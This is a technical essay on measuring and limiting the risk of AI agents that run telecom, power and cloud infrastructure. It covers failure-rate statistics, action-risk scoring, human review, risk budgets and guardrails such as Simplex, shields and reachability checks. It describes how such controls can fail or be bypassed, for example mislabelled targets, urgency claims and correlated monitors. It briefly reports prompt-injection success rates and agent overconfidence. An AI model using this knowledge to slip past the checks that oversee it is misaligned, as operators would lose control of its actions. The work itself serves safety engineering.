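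These methods are promising, but they can make an error look much rarer than it is. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, importance sampling gave about a seventy-fifth of the true rate because the altered model never wrote the insecure programs that the real one did. Their extrapolation from the same runs was only about 30% too high. Yang and colleagues also warn that samples can look well behaved even when an entire type of failure is missing from them.

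Most of these methods also hold the input fixed and measure only the randomness in the model's output, but an agent's mistakes depend heavily on the state of the network. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for varied inputs by estimating each test query's probability of causing a failure, then extrapolating from the ten highest. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. They assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in service. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that such forecasts usually overestimate the risk, but underestimate it when the test set misses a rare type of input that often causes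 failure.

An operator could use these estimates to compare two models or to find weaknesses before deployment. They are less reliable for showing that a model's error rate is below a set limit. They can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so an estimate should be no more than a tenth of the limit. Several methods also need the model's weights or its full output probabilities, so an operator that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to run them.

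### Splitting the claim across layers

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the whole system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

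Suppose the telecom operator has a guardrail that misses one dangerous command in 100. The agent is then allowed to issue one severe command a year instead of one in 100 years. To show that the agent stays within this limit, the operator needs about 550,000 changes, or three years of operation, without a severe command, including any that the guardrail blocked. The operator must also test the guardrail's miss rate, which by the rule of three takes about 300 dangerous commands, all of them stopped.

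An agent this good would take 300 years to produce 300 dangerous commands, so testers have to write most of them, and the ones they write may not resemble the agent's real mistakes. The agent from the earlier example, which issues 18 severe commands a year, would fail its half of the test within weeks. Its guardrail could miss only one in 1,800, and to show that, it would have to stop every one of about 5,500 dangerous commands.

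When a claim depends on two 95% bounds, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10%. To be 95% sure of the combined claim, the operator can set each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7. The agent then needs 3.7 clean years and the guardrail about 370 commands.

The larger problem is that the split assumes the two layers fail independently. Suppose that 1% of changes take place during storms, when equipment fails in unusual combinations and both layers perform badly:

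| | Ordinary conditions | Storms | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Severe commands per million changes | 1 | 450 | 5.5 |
| Dangerous test commands the guardrail misses | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Severe outages per year | 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The agent issues one severe command a year, and the guardrail misses 1% of test commands spread evenly across the year's changes. Multiplying these rates gives one outage every 100 years. The actual rate is one every two and a half years, because the agent makes most of its severe errors when the guardrail is weakest. In general, the chance that both layers fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates, which is positive whenever the same situations are hard for both.

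Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separately written programs fail together. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that using different versions still improves reliability somewhat. Two language models that learned from much of the same text probably have more in common than those 27 programs did. An operator that uses one model to check another should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, and adding a third model with the same blind spot would help very little.

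Testing directly whether programs fail independently is no easier than the original problem. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were 1,000 times higher, a century of testing would still probably show none.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to combine two layers without estimating how dependent they are, and Burns and Littlewood extend the method to real-time systems in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. One layer must be so simple that it may contain no faults. A faultless guardrail stops every dangerous command, in storms as well as in calm weather. The operator can therefore multiply the agent's error rate by the chance that the guardrail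 has a fault, instead of by the share of commands it misses. If the agent issues one severe command a year and engineers are 99% sure that the guardrail is faultless, the expected rate is at most one outage in 100 years.

That 99% is a judgement about a design, so proof and inspection can support it better than counting trials. A fixed cap on how many routers one command may affect could justify that figure, but a screening model could not, nor could a perfect rule that relies on false telemetry.

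### When the count has to start again

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier updates the model every three months, no version runs for more than a quarter of a year, and the lowest upper bound the rule of three can give is 12 severe outages a year. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that any bug fix may introduce a new and worse fault, and that only another long clean run can show that it hasn't.

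Salako and Muhammad describe research that applies evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, provided the assessor can argue that the new version is an improvement. That argument is reasonable for a small correction to ordinary code but much harder to make for a retrained model because, as Ladkin points out, even the order of the training data can alter behaviour. The operator should at least control when updates happen, rerun its stored test cases on each new version and keep its guardrails separate from the model, so that updates don't change them. Even then, the new model may produce kinds of dangerous commands that the guardrails have never handled.

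Changes in the network weaken the record in the same way, but nobody announces them. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. New radio equipment or a different alarm format could affect the agent's error rate as much as a new model would.

One remedy is to count separately for each set of conditions, as Salako and Muhammad do when they restrict their calculation to a particular combination of road, weather and speed. Separate counts show how little evidence there is for the conditions that matter most. Storms account for only 1,825 of the telecom agent's changes each year, so three years without an error rule out only storm error rates above about 550 in a million, which is 100 times the limit on the agent's average error rate.

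Operators that use the same model could pool their records. A hundred similar companies would collect 300 years of experience in three years, which is enough if their errors are independent. But a shared model can make correlated errors. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of companies, *m*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 100 companies count as about nine and would need 33 years to collect the equivalent of 300 years of independent experience.

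## Scoring each proposed action

An agent's test record describes thousands of changes together, but the operator also has to decide whether to allow each new command. An action-risk score estimates, before a command runs, how likely the command is to be wrong and how much damage it would do if it were. The score leads to one of five verdicts: execute, execute in part, simulate, ask a person or refuse.

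### What goes into the score

The probability of error is the chance that the command is wrong for the network as it stands now. The operator can estimate it from the record of similar commands and should raise it for a command unlike any before. Severity is how badly each affected customer suffers: slow video is a nuisance, but a failed emergency call can kill. Blast radius gives the number of customers, and reversibility largely determines how long they suffer. For an outage, these combine simply:

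harm = customers affected × minutes until service returns × cost per customer-minute.

A fast rollback can therefore be worth as much as a small blast radius. Halving either one halves the harm.

An action's blast radius is easy to underestimate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' actions, separates the systems an action affects directly from those that depend on them. Restarting a DNS server directly affects one machine, but every service that looks up addresses there may fail. The operator needs to count those services too, which requires an accurate map of dependencies.

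The framework also distinguishes restoring data from undoing real-world consequences. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, grades irreversibility from 0 to 1. Reading data scores 0, a database insertion with rollback 0.20, a deletion with a way to restore the data 0.70, and an email or other external message 0.80. These are defaults, which operators should override if their backups or approval steps differ. If nobody has tried restoring from the backup, a deletion should score close to 1.

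Current state can change any of these inputs. Restarting one of two servers is harmless at 4 a.m. but risky at 6 p.m., when the other can't carry the whole load. It is also risky while another team is repairing the other server. Bilal and colleagues give examples of conditions that a proposed action should meet in the current state: response times stay within a limit, enough of the error budget remains, the number of affected users stays under a cap, and critical services remain reachable. They don't claim that existing systems check them all.

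The time available limits the choice of verdict. A ten-minute simulation is no use to a grid that is 90 seconds from collapse.

### Classes, scores and optimisation

The simplest design sorts actions into fixed classes. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes one for responding to intruders in a computer network. The system reads data automatically. It takes reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. Irreversible steps need a person's approval. The system must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes.

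Anyone can read and check such a list, and it requires no probabilities. But the classes depend on judgement. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it, presumably because the interruption can do lasting harm. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), broad classes block safe actions, while narrow ones are a burden to maintain.

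*Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage* (Potluri, 2026) gives each action of a cloud-management agent a blast-radius score: 0.1 for commands that only read, 0.4 for reversible changes such as restarts and updates, and 0.9 for commands that delete or terminate. Actions with low scores run automatically, those with high scores go to a person, and policy rules decide the rest. Because the score depends only on the type of command, it makes no finer distinctions than a class system would. An update scores 0.4 whether it affects one antenna or the core. The range of scores is also too narrow. The highest score is only 2.25 times the score for a reversible change, while the ratio between core and cell errors in the telecom example is 8,000.

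Bilal and colleagues propose a score with more inputs:

Risk = *α* × Blast + *β* × Novelty + *γ* × (1 − Coverage),

where coverage measures how well the operator's tests exercise the part of the system that is changing. The action may run only if its score is below a threshold. The trouble lies in the addition. Suppose all three inputs run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. A routine core change with a blast of 1, novelty of 0.1 and coverage of 0.9 scores 0.40. An unusual antenna adjustment with a blast of 0.05, novelty of 0.7 and coverage of 0.5 scores 0.42. Any threshold that admits the antenna adjustment also admits the core change. A separate cap on blast radius would prevent this.

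Constrained optimisation compares an action with its alternatives. Bilal and colleagues write it as

minimise Impact(*a*) + *λ* × Risk(*a*), subject to *g*(*a*) = 1,

where *a* is an action, *λ* sets how heavily risk counts, and *g* is a gate that equals 1 only if the action passes every mandatory check. A good score can't compensate for failing the gate. They present this as a template, and each operator has to define and calibrate the terms.

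Suppose a site in the telecom network is dropping calls because its link to the core is congested. The operator measures impact as the customer-minutes lost even if the action works, measures risk as the expected loss from error, and sets *λ* to 1:

| Option | Impact | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Tilt one antenna to move some callers to another site | 2,000 | 60 | 2,060 |
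| Change routing in the region | 500 | 4,800 | 5,300 |

The antenna option has the lowest total. The routing figure assumes that one such change in 10,000 causes a 48-million-minute outage. If the estimate were one in 100,000, the routing total would be 980, and routing would be chosen instead. An optimiser is especially vulnerable to a mistaken estimate, because the option with the lowest total is often the one whose risk somebody has underestimated. A gate that bars unsupervised changes to regional routing gives the same result under either estimate.

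The designs work best together. Classes should decide the extreme cases, such as reading data and deleting databases, where the answer shouldn't depend on an estimate. A score can sort the actions in between, and optimisation can choose among those already allowed.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person makes sense when the errors it prevents are worth more than the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the probability that the command is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong command runs, *c* the cost of a review and *m* the share of wrong commands that the reviewer misses. Acting without review has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking costs *c* plus the harm from the errors that get past the reviewer, *pmL*. Acting is cheaper when

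*pL* < *c* + *pmL*, or *p* < *c* ÷ [(1 − *m*)*L*].

If a review costs $50 and the reviewer misses 30% of errors, reviewing a command that could do $2,000 of harm is worthwhile only when the chance that the command is wrong exceeds 50 ÷ (0.7 × 2,000), or about 3.6%. For a command that could do $5 million of harm, the threshold is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the possible harm is below about $71, a review costs more than it saves on average, even when the command is certain to be wrong.

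The formula lets the agent act alone more often when reviewers are poor, because their review is worth less. If they miss 90% of errors, the threshold for the $5 million command rises to 10 in 100,000. This is correct if acting and asking are the only options, but the operator can also refuse the command. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies can qualify agents for deployment, finds that the assumed quality of human review, not the agent's ability, determines how much of the reliability range is achievable. An operator should therefore measure *m* before relying on it.

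The option with the lower expected loss can still be too risky. Suppose a core change has a one in 10,000 chance of a severe error. Asking has the lower expected loss, but it still leaves a 3 in 100,000 chance of that error. This is 11 times the 2.7 in a million that the operator's yearly ceiling allows for each core change.

During a fault, waiting for an answer has a cost as well. Let *D* be the harm that the fault does during the wait. The operator loses *D* only if the command was right, since delaying a wrong command does no harm, and the threshold becomes

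*p* < (*c* + *D*) ÷ [(1 − *m*)*L* + *D*].

If the fault costs $100 a minute and an answer takes ten minutes, *D* is $1,000. The threshold rises from 3.6% to 44% for the $2,000 command, and from 1.4 to 30 in 100,000 for the $5 million one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a similar penalty for waiting and adds the option of searching for the answer first. In one of its examples, the agent asks at once if the penalty for a question is 1.5 units or less. If the penalty is 60 units, the agent asks only after six searches have failed. For a network agent, the quickest search is often another look at the telemetry.

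The delay term creates a loophole, because anyone who declares a change urgent reduces the scrutiny it gets. According to TelSoc, the contractor Nokia rated a firewall upgrade both urgent and "no impact" before the Optus emergency-call failure in Australia in September 2025, and the change bypassed a deeper engineering review. RNZ (2025) reports that the chosen method shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. The operator should calculate *D* from measured harm rather than accept the proposer's word. It should also raise *p* during a fault, when telemetry is least reliable.

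### Why expected loss fails for catastrophes

Expected loss is a sensible guide for an operator that takes the same risk many times and can absorb each loss. It is a poor guide if a single loss could bankrupt the company or kill people, because later savings can't make up for such a loss. The formula would let an agent risk any harm, however large, if the estimated probability of error were low enough.

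Conditional value at risk (CVaR) concentrates on the worst outcomes. The operator picks a share of outcomes to worry about, such as the worst 1%. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of that group, and CVaR is the average loss within it. If VaR*ᵤ* is the loss that a share *u* of outcomes does not exceed, then

CVaR*_q* = 1/(1 − *q*) × ∫ VaR*ᵤ* d*u*, integrating from *q* to 1,

with *q* = 0.99 for the worst 1%. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies both measures to the losses from an agent's whole run.

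A command with a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss has the same expected loss, $100, as one with a one in 50,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss.

| Measure | 10% chance of $1,000 | 1 in 50,000 chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 | $100 |
| VaR, worst 1% | $1,000 | $0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 50,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |

If a catastrophic error causes one fixed loss and is rarer than the chosen tail, VaR misses it completely and CVaR equals the expected loss divided by the tail's probability. CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes therefore ranks two such commands exactly as expected loss does. CVaR shows the full loss only when the tail is no wider than the error's probability, but the operator then needs reliable estimates of one-in-50,000 events.

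*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a related measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Before each step, the system samples several possible results, scores how bad each would be and averages the worst scores. On GPT-5.2, 48% of attacks that slip malicious instructions into an agent's input succeeded against the full system, and 78% succeeded when an ordinary average replaced the tail measure. The 78% is higher than the 70% that succeeded with no defence, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the tail measure contributes. The recommended setting covers roughly the worst 5% of sampled outcomes, which is much too broad for severe errors on infrastructure.

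A flat prohibition needs no probabilities. The operator removes the command from the agent's permissions, and the agent can't run it however confident it is or however urgent the situation. The drawback is that the agent can't act even when the command is right. This matters little for deleting a database, which is rarely urgent, but it matters a lot for cutting power to part of a city, which may be the only way to save the rest of a grid. Prohibition is better where the worst case is unacceptable at any plausible probability, while CVaR is more useful where the worst case is damaging but survivable.

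### Four actions worked through

The telecom operator can now score four commands, using a $50 review that misses 30% of errors. The harms and error rates are invented.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Act alone if error chance is below | Estimated error chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Under $71 | Any | 1 in 100 | Execute |
| Restart one redundant function | $2,000 | 3.6% | 1 in 200 | Execute |
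| Change routing in a region | $5 million | 1.4 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Simulate, ask, then execute in part |
| Delete the subscriber database | $500 million | 1.4 in 10 million | Unknown | Refuse |

Reading telemetry changes nothing, but the agent still needs limits on which customer data it may see and how often it may query each device, because constant polling can overload old equipment.

The restart is safe because a second copy of the function carries the load. If that copy is down, a bad restart might do $200,000 of harm, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 2,800. The 1 in 200 chance of error is then far too high, so the agent should ask or wait until the second copy is back.

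For the routing change, acting alone has an expected cost of $5,000 and asking costs $1,550. If a simulation first catches 90% of errors, the cost of asking falls to $200, not counting the simulation. This still leaves a 3 in 100,000 chance of a severe error, which is above the operator's limit. The operator can reduce the harm by starting with one router that serves 5,000 customers. A two-hour outage there would lose 600,000 customer-minutes, which is below the operator's one-million threshold for a severe error. This works only if the mistake shows up at the first router and something stops it from spreading.

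The formula gives the wrong answer for the database, because it would let an agent delete every customer's record without asking if the agent put its chance of error at one in 10 million. The operator should not give the agent permission to run the delete command. If somebody needs to delete the database, it is safer to block access first, test a backup and erase the data a month later, so that a mistake noticed within the month can be reversed.

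### When the error estimate is wrong

The most convenient source for *p* is the agent's own stated confidence. An estimate is calibrated if, among commands the agent gives a 90% chance of being right, 90% are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that giving every command the same estimate can be perfectly calibrated, yet doesn't help identify which commands are more likely to fail.

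If the telecom agent that makes half of its errors on the core assigns 99.9% confidence to every change, it is perfectly calibrated over the year. Yet it gets 2.5% of core changes wrong, 25 times the 0.1% error rate implied by its confidence. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with more weight on larger groups, so this agent would get a perfect score of zero.

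In practice, agents also tend to be overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence and found that their stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The paper suggests that this happens because agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how one weak early step can leave an agent highly confident in a completely wrong result. A network agent that relies on old manuals and chat logs is probably prone to the same problems.

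An operator can use past outcomes to correct the agent's stated confidence. If only 95% of the commands the agent rated 99% likely to be right were right, the operator treats 99% as 95%. This works for common errors, but checking an error rate of 1.4 in 100,000 takes about 210,000 changes without an error, or more than 57 years of core changes. Developers can also train the agent by rewarding confidence that matches the result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this in text-based simulated environments. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. This training could help an operator send difficult kinds of fault to a person early, but it wouldn't identify the one bad command in an easy job.

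Using low stated confidence to increase scrutiny is therefore safer than using high confidence to reduce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. High confidence can't override the other two conditions. For commands that could do severe harm, the operator should base the verdict on the harm and treat any very small *p* as unproven.

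### The same command in a different setting

A risk score can also be too low because the command has worked in other circumstances. In July 2022 the Canadian telecom company Rogers was carrying out the sixth of seven phases of a network upgrade. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which consultants wrote for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, reports that Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk. The company's risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier phases succeeded, and it rated the sixth as low risk. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval.

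The sixth phase was a different kind of change. Staff deleted a filter on the distribution routers. Those routers then sent the core routers more routing information than they could process. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. No AI agent was involved, but a risk score based on an agent's record could be wrong in the same way.

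The case also bears on how to score blast radius and reversibility. A command on one set of routers brought down another, so a blast radius that counted only the routers receiving the command would have been far too small. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, which made it hard to tell which one to reverse, and finding the cause took about 14 hours. A change may therefore be harder to undo when it is made alongside others. The CRTC reports that Rogers' new algorithm would have rated the change as high risk, but cautions that only use in practice can show how well the algorithm works.

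Checking the live state just before execution is a partial remedy. Potluri's system looks up whether the target is currently part of the production network, which serves customers. In a test with 100 prompts, this check alone accounted for 43% of the correct refusals. It caught commands whose wording the earlier filter didn't recognise, such as purging a message queue. However, this was one engineer's small test, and the check depends on correct labels. A command aimed at a production server mislabelled as a test machine would pass the check.

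The operator should also inspect the result, since a repair can succeed and still leave damage. *InfraBench* (2026) reviewed the action logs of 515 trials of infrastructure agents for problems such as destructive disk operations and unsafe restarts, and separately checked the state the agents left behind. The two methods exposed different risks, so an operator that updates its error estimates from only one will miss some failures.

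### Safe steps that add up to a dangerous sequence

Even accurate scores for single commands can understate the risk of a sequence. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of a severe error, the chance of at least one such error in a 40-step sequence can be as high as 40 in 1,000, or 4%. *TRACE* (2026) applies this rule, called the union bound, to long conversations with a language model. The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent.

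Errors can also cause later errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions each do more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In one example, the expected harm from an action starts at a third of the cost of reviewing it, so no single review seems worthwhile. Reviewing about a fifth of the actions still gives the lowest total cost, because it stops some mistakes before others build on them.

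A sequence of actions can be dangerous even when no single step is an error. Suppose two routers serve a region and either can carry its traffic. The agent takes one out of service for an update, which is safe. Twenty minutes later it restarts the other, which its class list marks as redundant, and the region goes offline. A guardrail can prevent this by scoring the state that each command would produce and refusing any command that would leave no working path.

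*SafetyDrift* (2026) keeps a running record of this kind for general agents. It covers how sensitive the data the agent has read is, how powerful its tools have become and whether its actions so far are reversible. The first two can only rise during a run, so an agent that has read a password counts as riskier from then on. Such a record captures only the dangers its designers thought to track, so two routers that share a power supply will look independent if nobody has recorded the connection.

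*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores a whole run. It applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses the results of earlier runs to set the threshold for accepting a new one, so that the average loss from accepted runs stays below a chosen level. The method allows steps within a run to depend on each other, but the earlier runs have to resemble the new one. Guaranteeing a rate of 2.7 in a million takes about 365,000 labelled runs, even if none of them failed. If each run made one core change, the telecom operator would need 100 years to collect that many.

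A cumulative risk budget is more practical. The telecom operator's ceiling of one severe outage in 100 years allows a total chance of about 27 in a million per day. Each core change's estimated chance of severe error is subtracted from that total, so three changes at nine in a million use up the day's budget and any more have to wait. Pan and colleagues include a similar shared budget in their system. Riskier early steps leave less for later ones. The system rejects a step that exceeds the remaining budget and tries another, stopping after about three failed retries. Removing the budget raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48% to 81%, a larger effect than removing any other component, although the earlier doubt about these comparisons applies here too. Tightening the budget blocked more harmful steps but also more harmless ones.

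A budget is only as accurate as the risk estimates deducted from it, and an overconfident agent will deduct too little for each change. The operator should count over a rolling 24 hours, because a budget that resets at midnight lets an agent use two days' worth within minutes. Agents that work on the same network must share one budget. The budget is also most likely to run out during a storm, when the network needs the most repairs, so the operator must have enough engineers on call to take over.

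## Limits and fallback controllers that do not depend on the AI

Some guardrails restrict which commands can reach the equipment, whatever the agent proposes, so unlike a risk budget, they don't need an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Engineers can prove that some of these guardrails work, which makes the proven ones the best candidates for the simple, possibly faultless layer that Littlewood and Rushby's approach requires. But every proof depends on assumptions about the equipment that may not hold in live infrastructure.

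### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a fallback controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the sequence, which repeats many times a second in fast systems:

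1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module uses a model of the equipment to predict the state that the action would produce.
3. It checks whether the fallback controller could keep the equipment safe from that state onwards.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The third step is stricter than checking that the next state is allowed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely, allowing for inertia.

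The system starts in a recoverable state. An action that leads to another recoverable state goes ahead, and any other action triggers the fallback controller, which by definition keeps the system in recoverable states. The system therefore never leaves them. This proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so an operator can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof, whereas test evidence has to be gathered again for each new version of the model.

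The complex controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

The decision module can identify recoverable states in two ways. Engineers can map them in advance, which makes the check fast but is very hard to do for large systems. Or the module can simulate the fallback controller from each proposed state until it reaches a state already known to be safe, such as a car at rest. Simulation copes better with large systems and changing conditions, but errors in its model of the system matter more the further ahead the simulation runs. Simulation also removes the need to verify the fallback controller, because if that controller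 fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the AI. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out valves or switches. A common remedy is to wait for a separate release condition, such as the end of a fixed delay or a person's approval.

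### Shields and barrier functions

A shield checks each action of a learned controller against written rules and replaces only those that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between one and two litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and up to one litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

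The software that builds the shield models the problem as a game in which the controller chooses the valve position and the tank then has the worst flows the model permits. It finds every state from which the controller could be forced to lose, and the shield forbids any action that might lead to one. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 to the forbidden 100. A simple alarm at 99 litres would come too late if the valve had just opened.

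Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and blocks no more actions than necessary, given its model of the environment. The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions or correct the controller's choice. A language model might ignore the list, so an operator would need the second kind. The shield must also stay in place after training, because a controller whose mistakes were always corrected may keep making them.

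The water-tank shield treats the valve as either open or closed. For equipment with continuous settings, engineers often use a control barrier function, as Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) did in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The function, *h*, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. An action is acceptable if

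d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose the 100-litre tank has a valve that can open partway, up to two litres a second, and that can change at any time. The margin is *h* = 100 − level. If nothing flows out, the margin shrinks at the rate of the inflow, and the condition becomes

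inflow ≤ *α* × (100 − level).

With *α* = 0.1 per second, the condition has no effect below 80 litres, because the valve can't exceed the limit. At 90 litres the limit is one litre a second, and at 95 it is half a litre a second. If the agent requests two litres a second at 90 litres, the guardrail allows one. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general method, which selects the permitted action closest to the one requested and so intervenes more gently than switching to a different controller.

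The inequality assumes continuous control, but a computer acts at intervals. In this example it has to recheck the level at least every ten seconds. If it allowed one litre a second at 90 litres and then waited 20 seconds, ten litres would overflow.

Barrier functions can also determine when a Simplex system switches to its fallback controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, and a conventional controller was the fallback. The decision module predicted the value of the barrier function *h* one time step ahead and subtracted the largest error the prediction could contain. It switched to the fallback if the result was zero or less, or if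 the state was so close to the edge of its operating range that the error bound might not hold.

Damare and colleagues tested a guardrail meant to keep the voltage within 3% of 480 volts by replacing the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the guardrail switched to the fallback controller about three time steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit, so it was not very restrictive. In separate runs under normal conditions it never intervened, and in the simplest configuration the neural network settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the fallback.

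The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and sending data there and back took longer than one time step. The decision module ran inside the grid simulator, so this delay affected the proposed commands but not the check on them. An operator whose agent runs in a distant data centre should keep the check close to the equipment.

The published applications in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) are mostly cars, drones and walking robots, whose motion follows well-known equations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) favours Simplex where computing power is limited, but says the method's success depends on finding a switching rule that is safe without sacrificing performance.

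### Checking networks and grids before a change

Engineers can check a change to a telecom or cloud network against rules before applying it, even though these networks have no single quantity like a water level. Bilal and colleagues point out that network operators have mature tools for this. Many test reachability, which means which parts of a network can send traffic to which others. Such a tool works out from the proposed configuration how each router would forward each type of traffic, and follows the traffic to its destination. It then compares the result with the operator's rules, such as "every cell site can reach the emergency call centre" or "no customer device can reach the network's control equipment".

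Suppose the telecom agent wants to send a region's traffic through a different router, where an old filter blocks emergency calls. Web pages and ordinary calls would still work, so a quick test after the change would pass. A reachability check run before the change would find the problem because it also covers emergency traffic.

The check also has to cover the steps between the old configuration and the new one. If one router starts sending traffic to a second while the second is still sending it to the first, the traffic loops between them, even though the old and new configurations are both sound.

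Reachability is only one kind of rule. A tool that only traced traffic would probably have approved the change that overloaded Rogers' core routers. To catch it, Rogers would have needed a rule limiting how many routes the core could receive.

Grid operators have long used the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after losing any one of them. To check a command, software simulates the grid as it would be after the command, removes one component, and recalculates the power flows and voltages to see whether any fall outside their limits. It then repeats this for each of the other components.

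Suppose three identical lines carry 180 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 100. An agent proposes to disconnect one for maintenance:

| | Before the command | After the command |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in service | 3 | 2 |
| Load on each line | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| Load on each remaining line if one fails | 90 MW | 180 MW |

No line is overloaded after the command, so a check of the immediate result would allow it. The N-1 check rejects it because one more failure would put 180 megawatts on a line that can carry 100.

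The rule covers only one failure at a time, but a storm can bring down two lines on the same towers. After any single failure, the grid may be unable to survive another until operators rearrange the flows, so any action an agent takes during that period needs a new check. The usual calculation models the grid after it has settled and can miss rapid voltage swings before then, which need a separate simulation.

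### Allowlists, caps and rollback

Some limits need hardly any model of the equipment. An article on EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, treats four safeguards as essential: a safe mode and limits on access, the size of a change and its speed.

An allowlist names the commands an agent may issue and blocks all others. It is safer than a list of forbidden commands because it also blocks dangerous commands that nobody thought to forbid. The equipment or a gateway in front of it should enforce the list through the agent's credentials, since a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. But credentials can grant more access than they appear to. If the agent may edit a script that another program runs with full access, the agent effectively has full access too.

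For the commands that remain, EngX recommends checking units as well as ranges. A pump controller that treats a target of 60 psi as 60 bar would aim for more than 14 times the intended pressure.

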